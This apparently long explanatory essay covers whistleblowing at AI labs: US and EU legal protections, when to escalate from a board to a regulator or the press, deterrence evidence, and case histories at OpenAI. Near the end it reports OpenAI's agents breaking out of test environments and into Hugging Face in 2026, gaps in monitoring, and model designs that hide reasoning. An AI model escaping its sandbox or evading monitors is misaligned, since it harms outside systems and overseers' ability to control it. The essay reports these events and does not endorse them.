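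### Legislatures

A member of Congress can write to a company within days and draw attention to a danger that no agency regulates. Compelling an answer usually takes a committee with subpoena power, and whether the committee uses that power depends on which party controls it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of them have signalled they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee that ignored a report in the autumn might therefore take it up in the new year.

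Senator Chuck Grassley said in *ICYMI*, a statement from his office, that AI whistleblowers had come to him because they thought things weren't right. But a legislator may be more interested in a public confrontation than in a careful inquiry, and few legislators have the staff to assess a technical claim. An employee who wants confidentiality should agree on it before handing over documents.

Legal protection is uneven. New York law counts Congress and its members as public bodies, and California protects people who give information to a public body conducting an investigation. It is less clear whether a private conversation with one senator counts as a report to "a federal authority" under SB 53.

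A legislator's interest does not prevent retaliation. Senator Grassley is one of the most prominent supporters of whistleblowers in Congress, but in July 2026 his office received an allegation that Meta had fired two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with him and the Senate Judiciary Committee. He described the allegation, which is unproven, in a letter to the company.

### Journalists

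A journalist can compare documents, look for other witnesses and ask the company to respond, but cannot make anyone answer. A story may appear within days, or take months if the reporter checks it thoroughly. A careful newspaper may withhold dangerous details at a source's request, but it usually has no legal duty to do so, and the source cannot control what a second newspaper does with the same material.

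None of the US laws in the table protects an employee who goes to the press. The EU Directive does in some cases. It protects a public disclosure if the person first told an authority, with or without telling the employer, and nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects someone who goes public at once because they reasonably believe either that the public faces imminent or obvious danger, or that an authority would expose them to retaliation or is unlikely to deal with the problem, for instance because it is colluding with the company.

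### Dangerous but lawful

Most of these laws protect someone who reports a violation. But the law often lags behind new technology, so an employee may see a serious danger without being able to name a law that anyone has broken.

Bullock and Arnold give an example from mid-2025. A lab's safety test shows that its new model can be persuaded to plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that employees think are easy to bypass, misrepresents the test results in public, and otherwise ignores the danger. An employee tells a government agency in confidence. Bullock and Arnold doubt that the employee could do anything if the company then fired the employee, because it is unclear whether the company had broken any law.

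SB 53 has since improved this employee's position in California, but only partly. Tens of millions of dollars is far below the $1 billion threshold, so the report would concern a catastrophic risk only if the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The ban on false statements also concerns catastrophic risk, so a lie about a smaller danger might not break it. If the lab had ignored its published safety framework, the employee could report that as a violation, but there might be none to report if the framework were vague enough to permit the release. The employee would have a stronger claim in New York, where a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety is enough.

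### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would extend this kind of protection to the whole country. It covers any violation of federal law connected with AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars for that danger. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, so an employee could report badly protected model weights before anyone stole them.

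Current and former employees and contractors could report to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. They would need only a reasonable belief. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights.

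Bullock and Arnold's employee would probably have a good claim under the bill, but the company could easily argue that it responded appropriately by adding safeguards. Gitau and colleagues object to the bill's wording because it allows this defence. The employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and the bill does not define an appropriate response, so even a cosmetic fix could leave the employee unprotected. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting reports of any substantial and specific danger, whatever the company did about it. This would lead to some reports about dangers the lab had already dealt with, but an investigator could dismiss those quickly.

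Other proposals would change who and what the bill covers. Gitau and colleagues want it to include violations of state AI laws, outside evaluators, and employees who refuse an order that they reasonably believe is unlawful. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests adding breaches of a company's internal protocols, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni as an example. Covering such breaches would make many reports easier to prove, since an investigator can compare what a lab did with what its rules required. But it could also encourage labs to write weaker rules, or none, so that they have less to breach.

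Critics also think the remedies don't suit how AI labs pay and employ people. An employee with a salary of $300,000 who spent a year out of work would receive $600,000 in double back pay, plus interest. The bill does not mention equity, and a court might not compensate the employee for $2 million in lost shares. Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity in the law, forbidding threats to a worker's visa, and presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. They would also fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation.

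Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill helps employees only after they have spoken, while a confidentiality agreement can deter them from speaking at all. They would therefore follow Rule 21F-17 and make it an offence for a company to impose such an agreement.

The most contested proposal is to protect disclosure to the public. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold consider its limits on recipients sensible, because a law that is too broad could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if reporting elsewhere had failed or would be futile, or if the danger were imminent and serious. Their exception is similar to the European one. It would help most where no agency has the power to act, but each employee could decide separately that a danger was imminent, and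 the most alarmed would act first. Protecting only disclosures that leave out dangerous technical detail would reduce this risk.

### What happened to the bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups sent the committee's chairman a letter of support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

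In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The bill was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but it is unclear whether Grassley's was one of them.

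Whistleblowers cannot yet rely on the protections in the whistleblower amendment to the defence bill. At the start of December, lawmakers were still negotiating the bill, and it was uncertain whether it would include the amendment. If Congress does not pass the protections before the new session begins in January, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### Regulators and boards or the press?

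A whistleblower has strong reasons to start with a board or regulator, which can stop a mistaken claim before it harms anyone and examine evidence that should stay secret. The law also usually protects people who report to either one. A journalist can't reliably offer any of these advantages.

The argument for going to the press is that it gets results. In the sixteen anonymous cases in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, insiders' concerns usually reached the public record mainly through the press. One case concerned a Meta document that allowed chatbots to talk to children in "romantic or sensual" ways. After Reuters published the story, Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

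AIWI's finding is weak evidence about which route works best. If an employee reports a problem to the board and the board fixes it, there may be no public record. A confidential report that a regulator is still investigating would also be missing from the public record. AIWI also selected its cases, and not every source worked at a lab, since one story relied partly on federal employees.

The consequences AIWI lists are also hard to attribute to press stories. French police raided xAI's offices days after the *Washington Post* reported on sexual images made with xAI's Grok model. But police usually need longer than that to prepare a raid, so they may have been planning this one before the story ran.

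Still, the Meta case shows when the press can be the better route. According to AIWI, the company's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, so another internal complaint might have achieved little. Meta could confirm that the document was real, and parents could understand it without technical help. Publishing it gave nobody a dangerous ability. By contrast, the public could not check an anonymous claim that a secret model is close to escaping control, and the evidence might be dangerous to publish.

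Even in the Meta case, reporters could publish the rules for the chatbots, but only an official investigation could compel the company to produce records. An employee with evidence of a violation can often go directly to an investigator and avoid the risk of publication. The press can add more when the conduct is lawful, because a regulator may have no power to stop it, but voters or customers may want to.

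### When to move to the next recipient

An employee does not have to try every recipient in order, and can reasonably skip one that is accused of the misconduct, cannot act before the harm occurs, or has no power over the problem. If managers are hiding a failed test from the board, the employee can go straight to the board. If the board approved the deception, a regulator is the better choice. New York law usually requires a good-faith attempt to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger.

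An employee whose complaint is rejected should consider how well the recipient investigated it. Suppose an employee is 80% sure that managers hid a failed test, and the board rejects the complaint after a careful inquiry. If such inquiries uphold 70% of true claims and 5% of false ones, the employee's confidence should fall to about 56%. In the earlier example, publication required 75% confidence and a report to a good investigator required 24%. The employee no longer has good enough grounds to go to a newspaper, but could still reasonably go to a regulator who will collect evidence independently.

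If the directors only asked the accused manager, and such an inquiry would uphold just 10% of true claims, their rejection should lower the employee's confidence only to about 79%. Silence after a reasonable deadline is even weaker evidence, since it may mean that nobody looked. The employee has reason to stop if the directors address the evidence, for example by replying, "We repeated the test with the hard tasks included, and here is the result." Being told that "the right people have considered this" is not enough if the employee knows that those people never saw the original score.

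The deadline should depend on the danger. A monthly update may be soon enough for a problem with record-keeping, but an employee who expects a dangerous release on Friday may have to tell the board and a regulator on the same day. Urgency alone does not justify calling a newspaper, because publication might not stop the release either.

Disappointment with an official answer is not enough to justify going to the press. The employee should have evidence that is still strong with the dangerous details removed, and a reason to think publication would change something. They should also have tried the recipients who could act in confidence, or have a specific reason to believe those recipients would fail. In the United States, they would probably also be giving up legal protection. The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers and works with AIWI, advises people to see a lawyer as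 early as possible. It is best to do this before the first report leaves the company, since a lawyer may find a protected recipient the employee has overlooked.

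## Does the possibility of disclosure change what companies do?

A safe way to reach a regulator can prevent misconduct even if nobody uses it, because managers who expect someone to report them may behave better. The value of a disclosure therefore includes deterring later misconduct by managers who fear another disclosure. If companies respond by hiding more, the resulting harm reduces that value.

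### The deterrence condition

Suppose a company would gain G from some misconduct and lose L if it came to light, and let r be the chance of exposure. A company that cares only about money refrains if

r × L > G

For example, a lab could launch a model a month early by skipping a safety test it has promised to run. The early launch is worth $30 million, and exposure would cost the lab $200 million in fines, delays and lost customers. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $10 million, so the lab skips the test. If a better reporting channel raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss is $40 million, and the lab runs the test.

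With these invented figures, the better channel changes the lab's decision only if the gain is between $10 million and $40 million. The lab would have turned down a smaller gain even without the better channel, and it will still take a larger one.

The condition also assumes that disclosure never hurts an honest company. Suppose false reports would impose the same loss on an honest lab 6% of the time. Running the test then reduces the risk from 20% to 6%, rather than to zero. That saves the lab $28 million on average, which is less than the test costs, so the lab skips it. Accurate reporting therefore deters misconduct better than careless reporting. Leaks of launch dates don't deter it at all, because they hurt honest and dishonest labs equally.

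### What the field studies found

Deterrence is hard to measure because misconduct that never happens leaves no record, though detection is easier to count. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) reports that American whistleblowers' healthcare lawsuits led to $26.47 billion in settlements up to 2012. But a rising total could mean either that whistleblowers were catching more fraud or that there was more fraud to catch.

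*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) provides the best evidence about the effect of the threat itself. It studies the SEC's reward programme, which began in 2011 and covered nearly all US public companies at once, so there was no obvious comparison group. But some states already rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, which could include accounting fraud at a company whose shares the state's pension fund owned. Berger and Lee used companies already exposed to such a law as the comparison group. After the SEC's programme began, the likelihood of accounting fraud at the other companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to this group.

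This fall is relative to how common fraud already was, which Berger and Lee take from Dyck, Morse and Zingales to be about 11% of large public companies. If that estimate is right, the programme stopped about 2 companies in every 100 from committing fraud. Berger and Lee could not observe fraud directly, so they used the F-score, a statistical estimate of how likely a company is to be manipulating its accounts. Some companies may have lowered their scores by getting better at making false accounts look normal. The comparison companies may also have responded to the new programme, which would mean the true effect was larger.

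In 2010, New York began rewarding and protecting people who report state tax fraud. According to Texas McCombs' *Protecting Tax Whistleblowers Pays Off*, researchers compared companies subject to the law with similar ones in neighbouring states. The share of income that companies paid in state tax rose by 7.1% on average, and by 34.9% among those that had avoided tax most aggressively.

A leak can also deter people it does not expose. In February 2008, the public learned that a former computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein had sold customer files to German intelligence, revealing hundreds of suspected tax evaders. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2021) examines how this first leak from a tax-haven bank affected other banks that had helped customers evade tax. In an earlier version of the study, Stolper reports that shares in 38 such banks operating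 in Switzerland fell by 2.2% over four days, after adjusting for the wider market. Shares in other Swiss banks did not fall unusually. Shares in the banks that US prosecutors investigated fell by 6.1%.

Share prices reflect only investors' expectations, but customers reacted too. In the first quarter of 2008, deposits in tax havens fell by more than 10% relative to deposits elsewhere, although some of that money may have gone to other hiding places. Later leaks had smaller effects, probably because bankers and customers already knew leaks could happen.

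Bank shares may have fallen in 2008 simply because investors feared bad publicity and a political crackdown. To test this, Johannesen and Stolper looked at a later scandal over the Swiss accounts of Uli Hoeness, a German football club president, which involved no leak of customer files. Bank shares did not react significantly, but they barely reacted to later leaks either, so the test cannot rule out publicity as the explanation.

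Leder-Luis studied how spending by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for disabled people and those over 65, changed after whistleblowers sued over particular kinds of billing. He grouped dozens of lawsuits into four cases and estimated what Medicare would otherwise have spent by looking at similar kinds of care or hospitals that the lawsuits had not affected. He found savings of $18.9 billion over five years, compared with $1.9 billion in settlements.

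Nearly all the savings, $17.46 billion, came from one case, in which hospitals manipulated their reported costs to collect extra payments meant for unusually expensive patients. The formula they exploited applied only until 2004, and the first lawsuit came in November 2002, so a change in the rules may explain part of the fall in payments. The other three cases saved about $1.5 billion in total, compared with settlements of about $1 billion. In one of them, spending on Botox ended up slightly higher than the estimate of what it would have been without a lawsuit. If Leder-Luis instead assumes that spending would have stayed level without the lawsuits, the total saving falls to $5.56 billion. He also chose some of the largest successful cases, so a typical lawsuit probably deters much less.

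*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) compared 317 large public companies whose employees had complained of retaliation between 2003 and 2010 with similar companies that had no known complaint (Newswise, *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*). For at least two years after the complaints, the accused companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively. But they had been more likely than the others to misreport beforehand (POGO, *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*), so some might have improved anyway after an unusually bad period.

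| Study | Whose conduct | Estimated change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and Lee | Companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards | 12–22% lower likelihood of fraud | Deterrence, since nobody had to report the company |
| Johannesen and Stolper | Banks and customers that the leak did not expose | Shares down 2.2%, deposits down over 10% | Deterrence, measured indirectly |
| Leder-Luis | Healthcare providers using the disputed billing | $18.9 billion saved, or $5.56 billion on a simpler assumption | A mixture, since some providers had been caught and others only warned |
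| Wilde | Companies that an employee had accused | Less misreporting for at least two years | The response to an accusation, not the effect on other companies |

Some organisations keep misbehaving after a disclosure. Of the famous cases that Beri and Baker studied, at least 67% involved an organisation that had faced whistleblowing before, and at least 53% involved one that faced it again. But most of these organisations had more than 10,000 employees, so they might well face several reports even if each one deterred some misconduct.

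### What carries over to AI labs

These studies concern fraud and tax, where misconduct can lead to large penalties. When a lab's conduct is dangerous but lawful, L is mainly damage to its reputation, which could mean lost customers, resignations or stricter laws. Managers can only guess how large L would be.

A lab may also gain so much from a release that the risk of exposure doesn't deter it. If releasing a model before a rival is worth $2 billion, a 20% chance of exposure deters the lab only if exposure would cost it more than $10 billion. Some disclosures might even help the lab, because customers and investors may be impressed that a model is alarmingly capable. Managers who believe a release is safe may not expect disclosure to hurt them.

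The threat of exposure should work better when a lab has made a specific public promise, because outsiders can see that the lab broke it. By May 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. Homewood, Williams and colleagues propose that independent reviewers check whether labs follow these frameworks, in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance, partly because research in other fields has found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. A review could therefore raise the chance of exposure without anyone having to act alone.

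### Did exposure cause the change?

Companies often change a practice after someone exposes it, but they might have changed it anyway. The clearest case at an AI lab is OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had used them for years, then reversed its position within weeks of the first news story. Meta's revision of its chatbot rules is also persuasive, because it changed the document that Reuters had just described.

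It is harder to explain why OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns in January 2026. AIWI had been campaigning for better policies, but SB 53, California's AI safety law, also took effect that month. If labs that the law doesn't cover made similar changes at the same time, the law would be a less likely explanation.

However, comparing a lab with its rivals can mislead, because exposure at one lab may change how the others behave. After the revelations about OpenAI, Anthropic told people who had signed its own non-disparagement agreements that they were free to disclose that they had signed. The exposure may have influenced both companies, so a simple comparison between them could make its effect look small.

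A new policy is also weaker evidence than a change in conduct. If someone reveals that a lab skipped its safety tests, the best sign of an effect is that later models go through the full tests. The lab could easily promise to take testing seriously without changing how it tests.

### When companies hide more

A company can also reduce its expected loss by making exposure less likely. Suppose 20 people know that a lab skipped a test, and each independently has a 1.1% chance of revealing it. The chance that someone reveals it is about 20%. If managers tell only five people, that chance falls to about 5%, which cancels the benefit of the better reporting channel in the earlier example.

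Such secrecy can make the lab less safe as well as less accountable. If fewer people read a test report, a mistake in it may go unnoticed. If managers stop writing down their reasons for a release, a later investigator will have less evidence. And if they keep safety staff out of the decision, they lose the advice of the people most likely to understand the danger.

Protective laws can encourage this too. Since SB 53 protects only staff who handle critical risks, a lab that feared reports could assign that work to fewer people. Texas McCombs reports that some companies responded similarly to New York's tax law: those with little business in the state reduced their number of establishments there.

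There is limited public evidence that AI labs tightened control in 2025 and 2026. The clearest example is OpenAI's reported use of a version of ChatGPT in February 2026 to find employees who might have spoken to the press. Critics also alleged that dismissals in October 2026 had a chilling effect on other staff. Neither example shows that employees now write less down, or that a lab has excluded its safety staff from decisions for fear of disclosure. Outsiders would struggle to detect either change, so the lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring.

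Outside reviews can have the same drawback. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves when a reviewer is present, and that reviewers could leak what they learn. They cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest that labs can choose which information to share, but a lab could also use that choice to withhold an embarrassing test result.

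Limiting access to model weights or source code does not in itself suggest that a lab is hiding something. It is more suspicious if the lab also restricts access to failed test results or objections to a release, especially if the safety team and the board can no longer see them.

Someone deciding whether to disclose should consider how other labs might react. Suppose a disclosure prevents 40 units of harm by deterring misconduct at other labs, but also makes those labs more secretive, so they miss problems that do 60 units of harm. The net effect at those labs is 20 units of harm, which the person should subtract from the disclosure's direct benefit. A leak full of trade secrets is more likely to have this result than a report to a regulator about one hidden test, because the leak gives even an honest lab a reason to trust its staff less.

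### Credible threats and blackmail

An employee might tell a manager, "Run the test before the launch, or I will report this to the attorney general." The manager may doubt the threat, because reporting after the launch could get the employee fired without undoing the release. The threat is more credible if the employee is protected from retaliation or if earlier reports have led to investigations.

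The threat becomes blackmail, in the ordinary sense of the word, if the employee offers to stay silent in return for money, a promotion or another personal benefit. The employee would then be selling their silence about something a regulator or the public may need to know. Asking the lab to run the test is different, but the employee still shouldn't promise silence about what has already happened. If managers have told the board that the model passed, the board needs to know this was false even if the lab runs the test the next day.

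What the employee threatens to disclose matters too. Someone who threatens to publish a model's weights unless the lab cancels a release puts the public at risk to gain leverage over the lab, even if they want nothing for themselves. The law on threats varies, and in some places it can be a crime to back a demand with a threat to report a real offence, so an employee should see a lawyer before making such a demand.

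A personal threat also gives guilty managers time to delete records or find a reason to dismiss the employee. Reporting without threatening first is usually safer. A lab can provide the deterrent itself with a standing rule that every failed safety test is reported to the board, and to a regulator if the board does not respond by a fixed date. Managers would know in advance that failures will be reported, and no employee could offer to keep a result quiet in exchange for a favour.

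## What AI lab insiders have disclosed, and what followed

Most of the well-known disclosures by AI lab insiders since 2023 have come from OpenAI. Some revealed specific conduct or documents that somebody could check. Others were warnings about where the technology is heading and contained few facts new to the public.

### The memo to OpenAI's board

In the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, sent the board's independent members a 52-page memo about the chief executive, Sam Altman. He accused Altman of repeatedly lying to executives and setting them against each other. Most of his evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and gave no details.

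More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Sutskever changed sides, and Altman returned within five days. Sutskever said he regretted his part, reportedly never resumed his duties, and resigned in May 2024, according to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*. Murati left that September.

A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety, and that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Much of what outsiders know about the memo comes from Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against the company. Sutskever said he had not checked some of Murati's second-hand claims with the people they concerned, and that he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters.

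Nobody has published a finding on whether each accusation was true. Murati fits Near and Miceli's definition of a whistleblower more clearly than Sutskever does, because he had a vote on the board and did not have to rely on someone else's power. The memo reached people who could act, and they did. But they kept the evidence from the staff, who therefore had little reason to support them.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

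Leopold Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's model weights and research secrets were poorly protected against foreign spies, and he shared it with a few colleagues. By his account, a major security incident some weeks later prompted him to share it with some board members too. He says that managers were unhappy the board had seen it and that human resources gave him a warning.

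In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that nobody outside the company knew what the two had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shown a harmless brainstorming document to three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said OpenAI had cited the security memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

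Aschenbrenner made two disclosures, a memo to the board and a document to outsiders, and the dispute is about which one led to his firing. The memo gained some support in July 2024, when *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company had not told the public. The hacker apparently did not reach the systems that held the models, so the report supports Aschenbrenner's general worry about security more than any claim that spies had stolen the weights. He later founded an investment fund that manages more than $1 billion.

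### Suchir Balaji on copyright

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped gather the data it trained its models on. He left in August 2024. In October he told *The New York Times* that the company's use of copyrighted material broke American law, and he published an essay making the legal argument. OpenAI replied that it used publicly available data in ways that fair use rules allow.

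The facts were hardly in dispute, since OpenAI had already told a British parliamentary committee that it could not train leading models without copyrighted material. Balaji's claim was mainly a legal opinion, though it came from someone who had seen the data. Courts have not found such questions simple. In a similar 2025 case against Anthropic, an American judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not.

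In November 2024, lawyers for the *Times* named Balaji in the newspaper's copyright suit against OpenAI as someone who might hold relevant documents. Police found him dead in his San Francisco flat on 26 November. He was 26. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. His parents dispute this, but no public evidence connects his death to his disclosure.

### Former staff and the restructuring

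In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief opposing any restructuring that would end a non-profit's control of the company. They said managers had told staff that this control was essential to OpenAI's mission and had used it to recruit them. Outsiders could not have known what managers said at staff meetings, but the court could check their account against documents and other witnesses.

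OpenAI replied that the non-profit would remain. In May it announced that the non-profit would keep control, and it finished the restructuring on that basis in October 2025. The company credited discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the brief was at most one influence among several. The signers were far from acting alone. They compared their recollections before filing, signed the brief by name, and left the decision to a judge.

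### Warnings inside OpenAI in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release by the advocacy group Demand Progress based on reporting in *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI says it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. No independent body has published a finding on why OpenAI dismissed her or on the safeguards.

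Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly to release the models on time, and the employees say no extra security followed. *The New York Times* saw the messages, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised that it needed to improve its security practices faster.

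The breach makes this the best-supported warning from any AI lab so far. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI also missed other signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. None of this proves that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, in late October, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. That suggests monitoring could have helped, although OpenAI built these monitors after it knew what to look for.

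The two had first gone to the people best placed to act, which is usually the right choice. The public learned of their emails only in September, after the harm had occurred.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It has not said publicly which information they allegedly mishandled, and they deny having passed any confidential information to outsiders.

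All three had campaigned to keep AI models' reasoning visible. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and safety staff read these steps to catch misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, researchers at several labs discussed new designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI, and Balesni discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He says that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. These details come from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article.

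Korbak had another reason to talk to outsiders, because he was OpenAI's technical contact for an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR investigate what OpenAI's agents had done. METR staff and a Redwood employee worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak complained internally that METR would get too little access, while a vice-president wanted to make sure METR could not see the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal message system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

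On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called the report confused, but he also said he worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI started looking for the source. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

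| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | Managers objected to Korbak's and Balesni's contacts with outside safety groups, and put nothing in writing | OpenAI has not described the information |
| The story about Astra | Investigators suspected Greenblatt, according to Balesni | None of the three was the source, and Greenblatt denies it too | Nobody has identified the source |
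| Signal | The company had not approved it, but it was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are normal security practice | Korbak used Signal with Greenblatt |
| An executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | Managers gave Wang this as the reason. She opened one message by mistake and reported it within minutes | Wang still had access to the inbox |
| Safety concerns | They played no part | Korbak believes they were the reason | All three had raised concerns openly |

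On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They pointed out that the Astra story had damaged their attempt to get labs to agree on limits. This makes it less likely that they leaked the story, but it doesn't answer a charge about other information. They also asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors as it had promised, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

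OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. But in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also claimed to have found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. It told NPR that the misconduct went beyond the work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

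If OpenAI is right, at least one of the three leaked or mishandled something important, and their record of safety work does not excuse it. If the researchers are right, they made no unauthorised disclosure, and OpenAI punished them for doing their jobs. They would then be whistleblowers only because they raised concerns inside the company. Balesni says he consulted his managers, a director and senior executives as he went, so his account does not describe someone acting alone.

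The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thinks OpenAI's record gives good reason to doubt its account, but accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence. Outsiders have no sound basis for choosing between the two accounts. Without naming anyone, OpenAI could publish the rule it says the researchers broke. Anthropic has a rule of this kind for its arrangement with METR. Staff should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures, which Anthropic considers likely to leak. The exception may be too broad, but employees can at least see what it covers.

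Without such a rule, colleagues have to guess. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he also wrote that he believed he was dismissed because he had spent months warning about monitoring. He has a personal stake in both claims, and nobody has surveyed the staff who remain.

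### Congress and the outside assessors

Within hours of the first news report, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams. OpenAI had not yet named the researchers or said what they had shared, so he could not have known whether they were whistleblowers. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a more careful letter. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies.

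The lawmakers wanted OpenAI to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information. They also wanted it to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. According to Constantin, they complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer eleven sets of questions. As members of the minority party, they could not compel an answer, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

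The wider dispute was over how much outsiders may see. In September, Altman had endorsed giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), which Koch wrote with two other supporters of AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. The article treats this as a contradiction, but a company can consistently welcome evaluators and forbid staff to choose what evaluators see. Whether OpenAI was consistent depends on how much access it then gave evaluators.

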